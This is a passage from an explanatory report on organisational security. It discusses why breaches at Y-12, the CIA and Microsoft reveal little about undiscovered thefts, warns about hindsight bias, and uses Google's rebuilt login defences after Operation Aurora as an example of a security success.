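This section covers Y-12, the CIA and Microsoft because they had money and authority, so their breaches can't show how often other organisations fail for lack of either. Someone who investigated only the four breaches at well-funded organisations would find that none came from a shortage of money, even though good funding would have cut the risk by a factor of ten.

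### The breaches and successes nobody studies

Investigators can study only the breaches that someone discovers. The trespassers at Y-12 gave themselves up, WikiLeaks published what it had received, and the State Department happened to have the right logs and people who used them. The CIA task force wrote that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Public inquiries, like the public record of weight thefts, therefore reveal little about quiet intelligence operations.

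Hindsight can also mislead investigators. After a break-in, they look for broken equipment and ignored warnings, and they usually find some. But if half of all secure sites have a broken camera at any given time, finding one at the site that had a break-in proves little. Comparing the victim with similar organisations helps. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this most thoroughly, by asking the other major American cloud companies about their practices. It found that Microsoft lacked controls its competitors had, which is better evidence of a cause than old keys alone would have been.

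It is also hard to learn from organisations that succeed, because nobody investigates a theft that didn't happen. Reputation is a poor guide to which organisations are secure. In June 2012, someone looking for a security programme to copy might well have chosen Y-12, which NNSA considered one of its better performers. A government assessment that May had found that its alarm system was very likely to detect intruders. The system did detect intruders in July, but the guards didn't respond properly.

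Google's protection of its login systems is a better example. In 2009, hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Google later linked these hackers to the group that stole Microsoft's key. After 2009, Google rebuilt its systems to record most of the login credentials it issued, so that a forged one wouldn't match its records. It also replaced keys automatically where it could and required staff to log in with physical security devices. The Board recommended several of these practices to the whole industry.

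No similar theft of Google's signing keys is publicly known. This is better evidence than reputation alone, because a group that later succeeded against Microsoft had also targeted Google. But most of the account comes from Google itself. The hackers may have found Microsoft easier and stopped trying elsewhere, or Google may have missed a theft. Google's success was also limited, since more than ten years after Aurora, Linwei Ding was still able to upload its chip secrets to his own account for almost a year.

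In 2009, Google was rich and had full control over its own systems, but it still suffered a breach and rebuilt its defences only afterwards. Microsoft knew about the same campaign and had the money to respond, but according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it didn't give enough priority to rebuilding its own defences until hackers had used one of its keys to read the commerce secretary's email.
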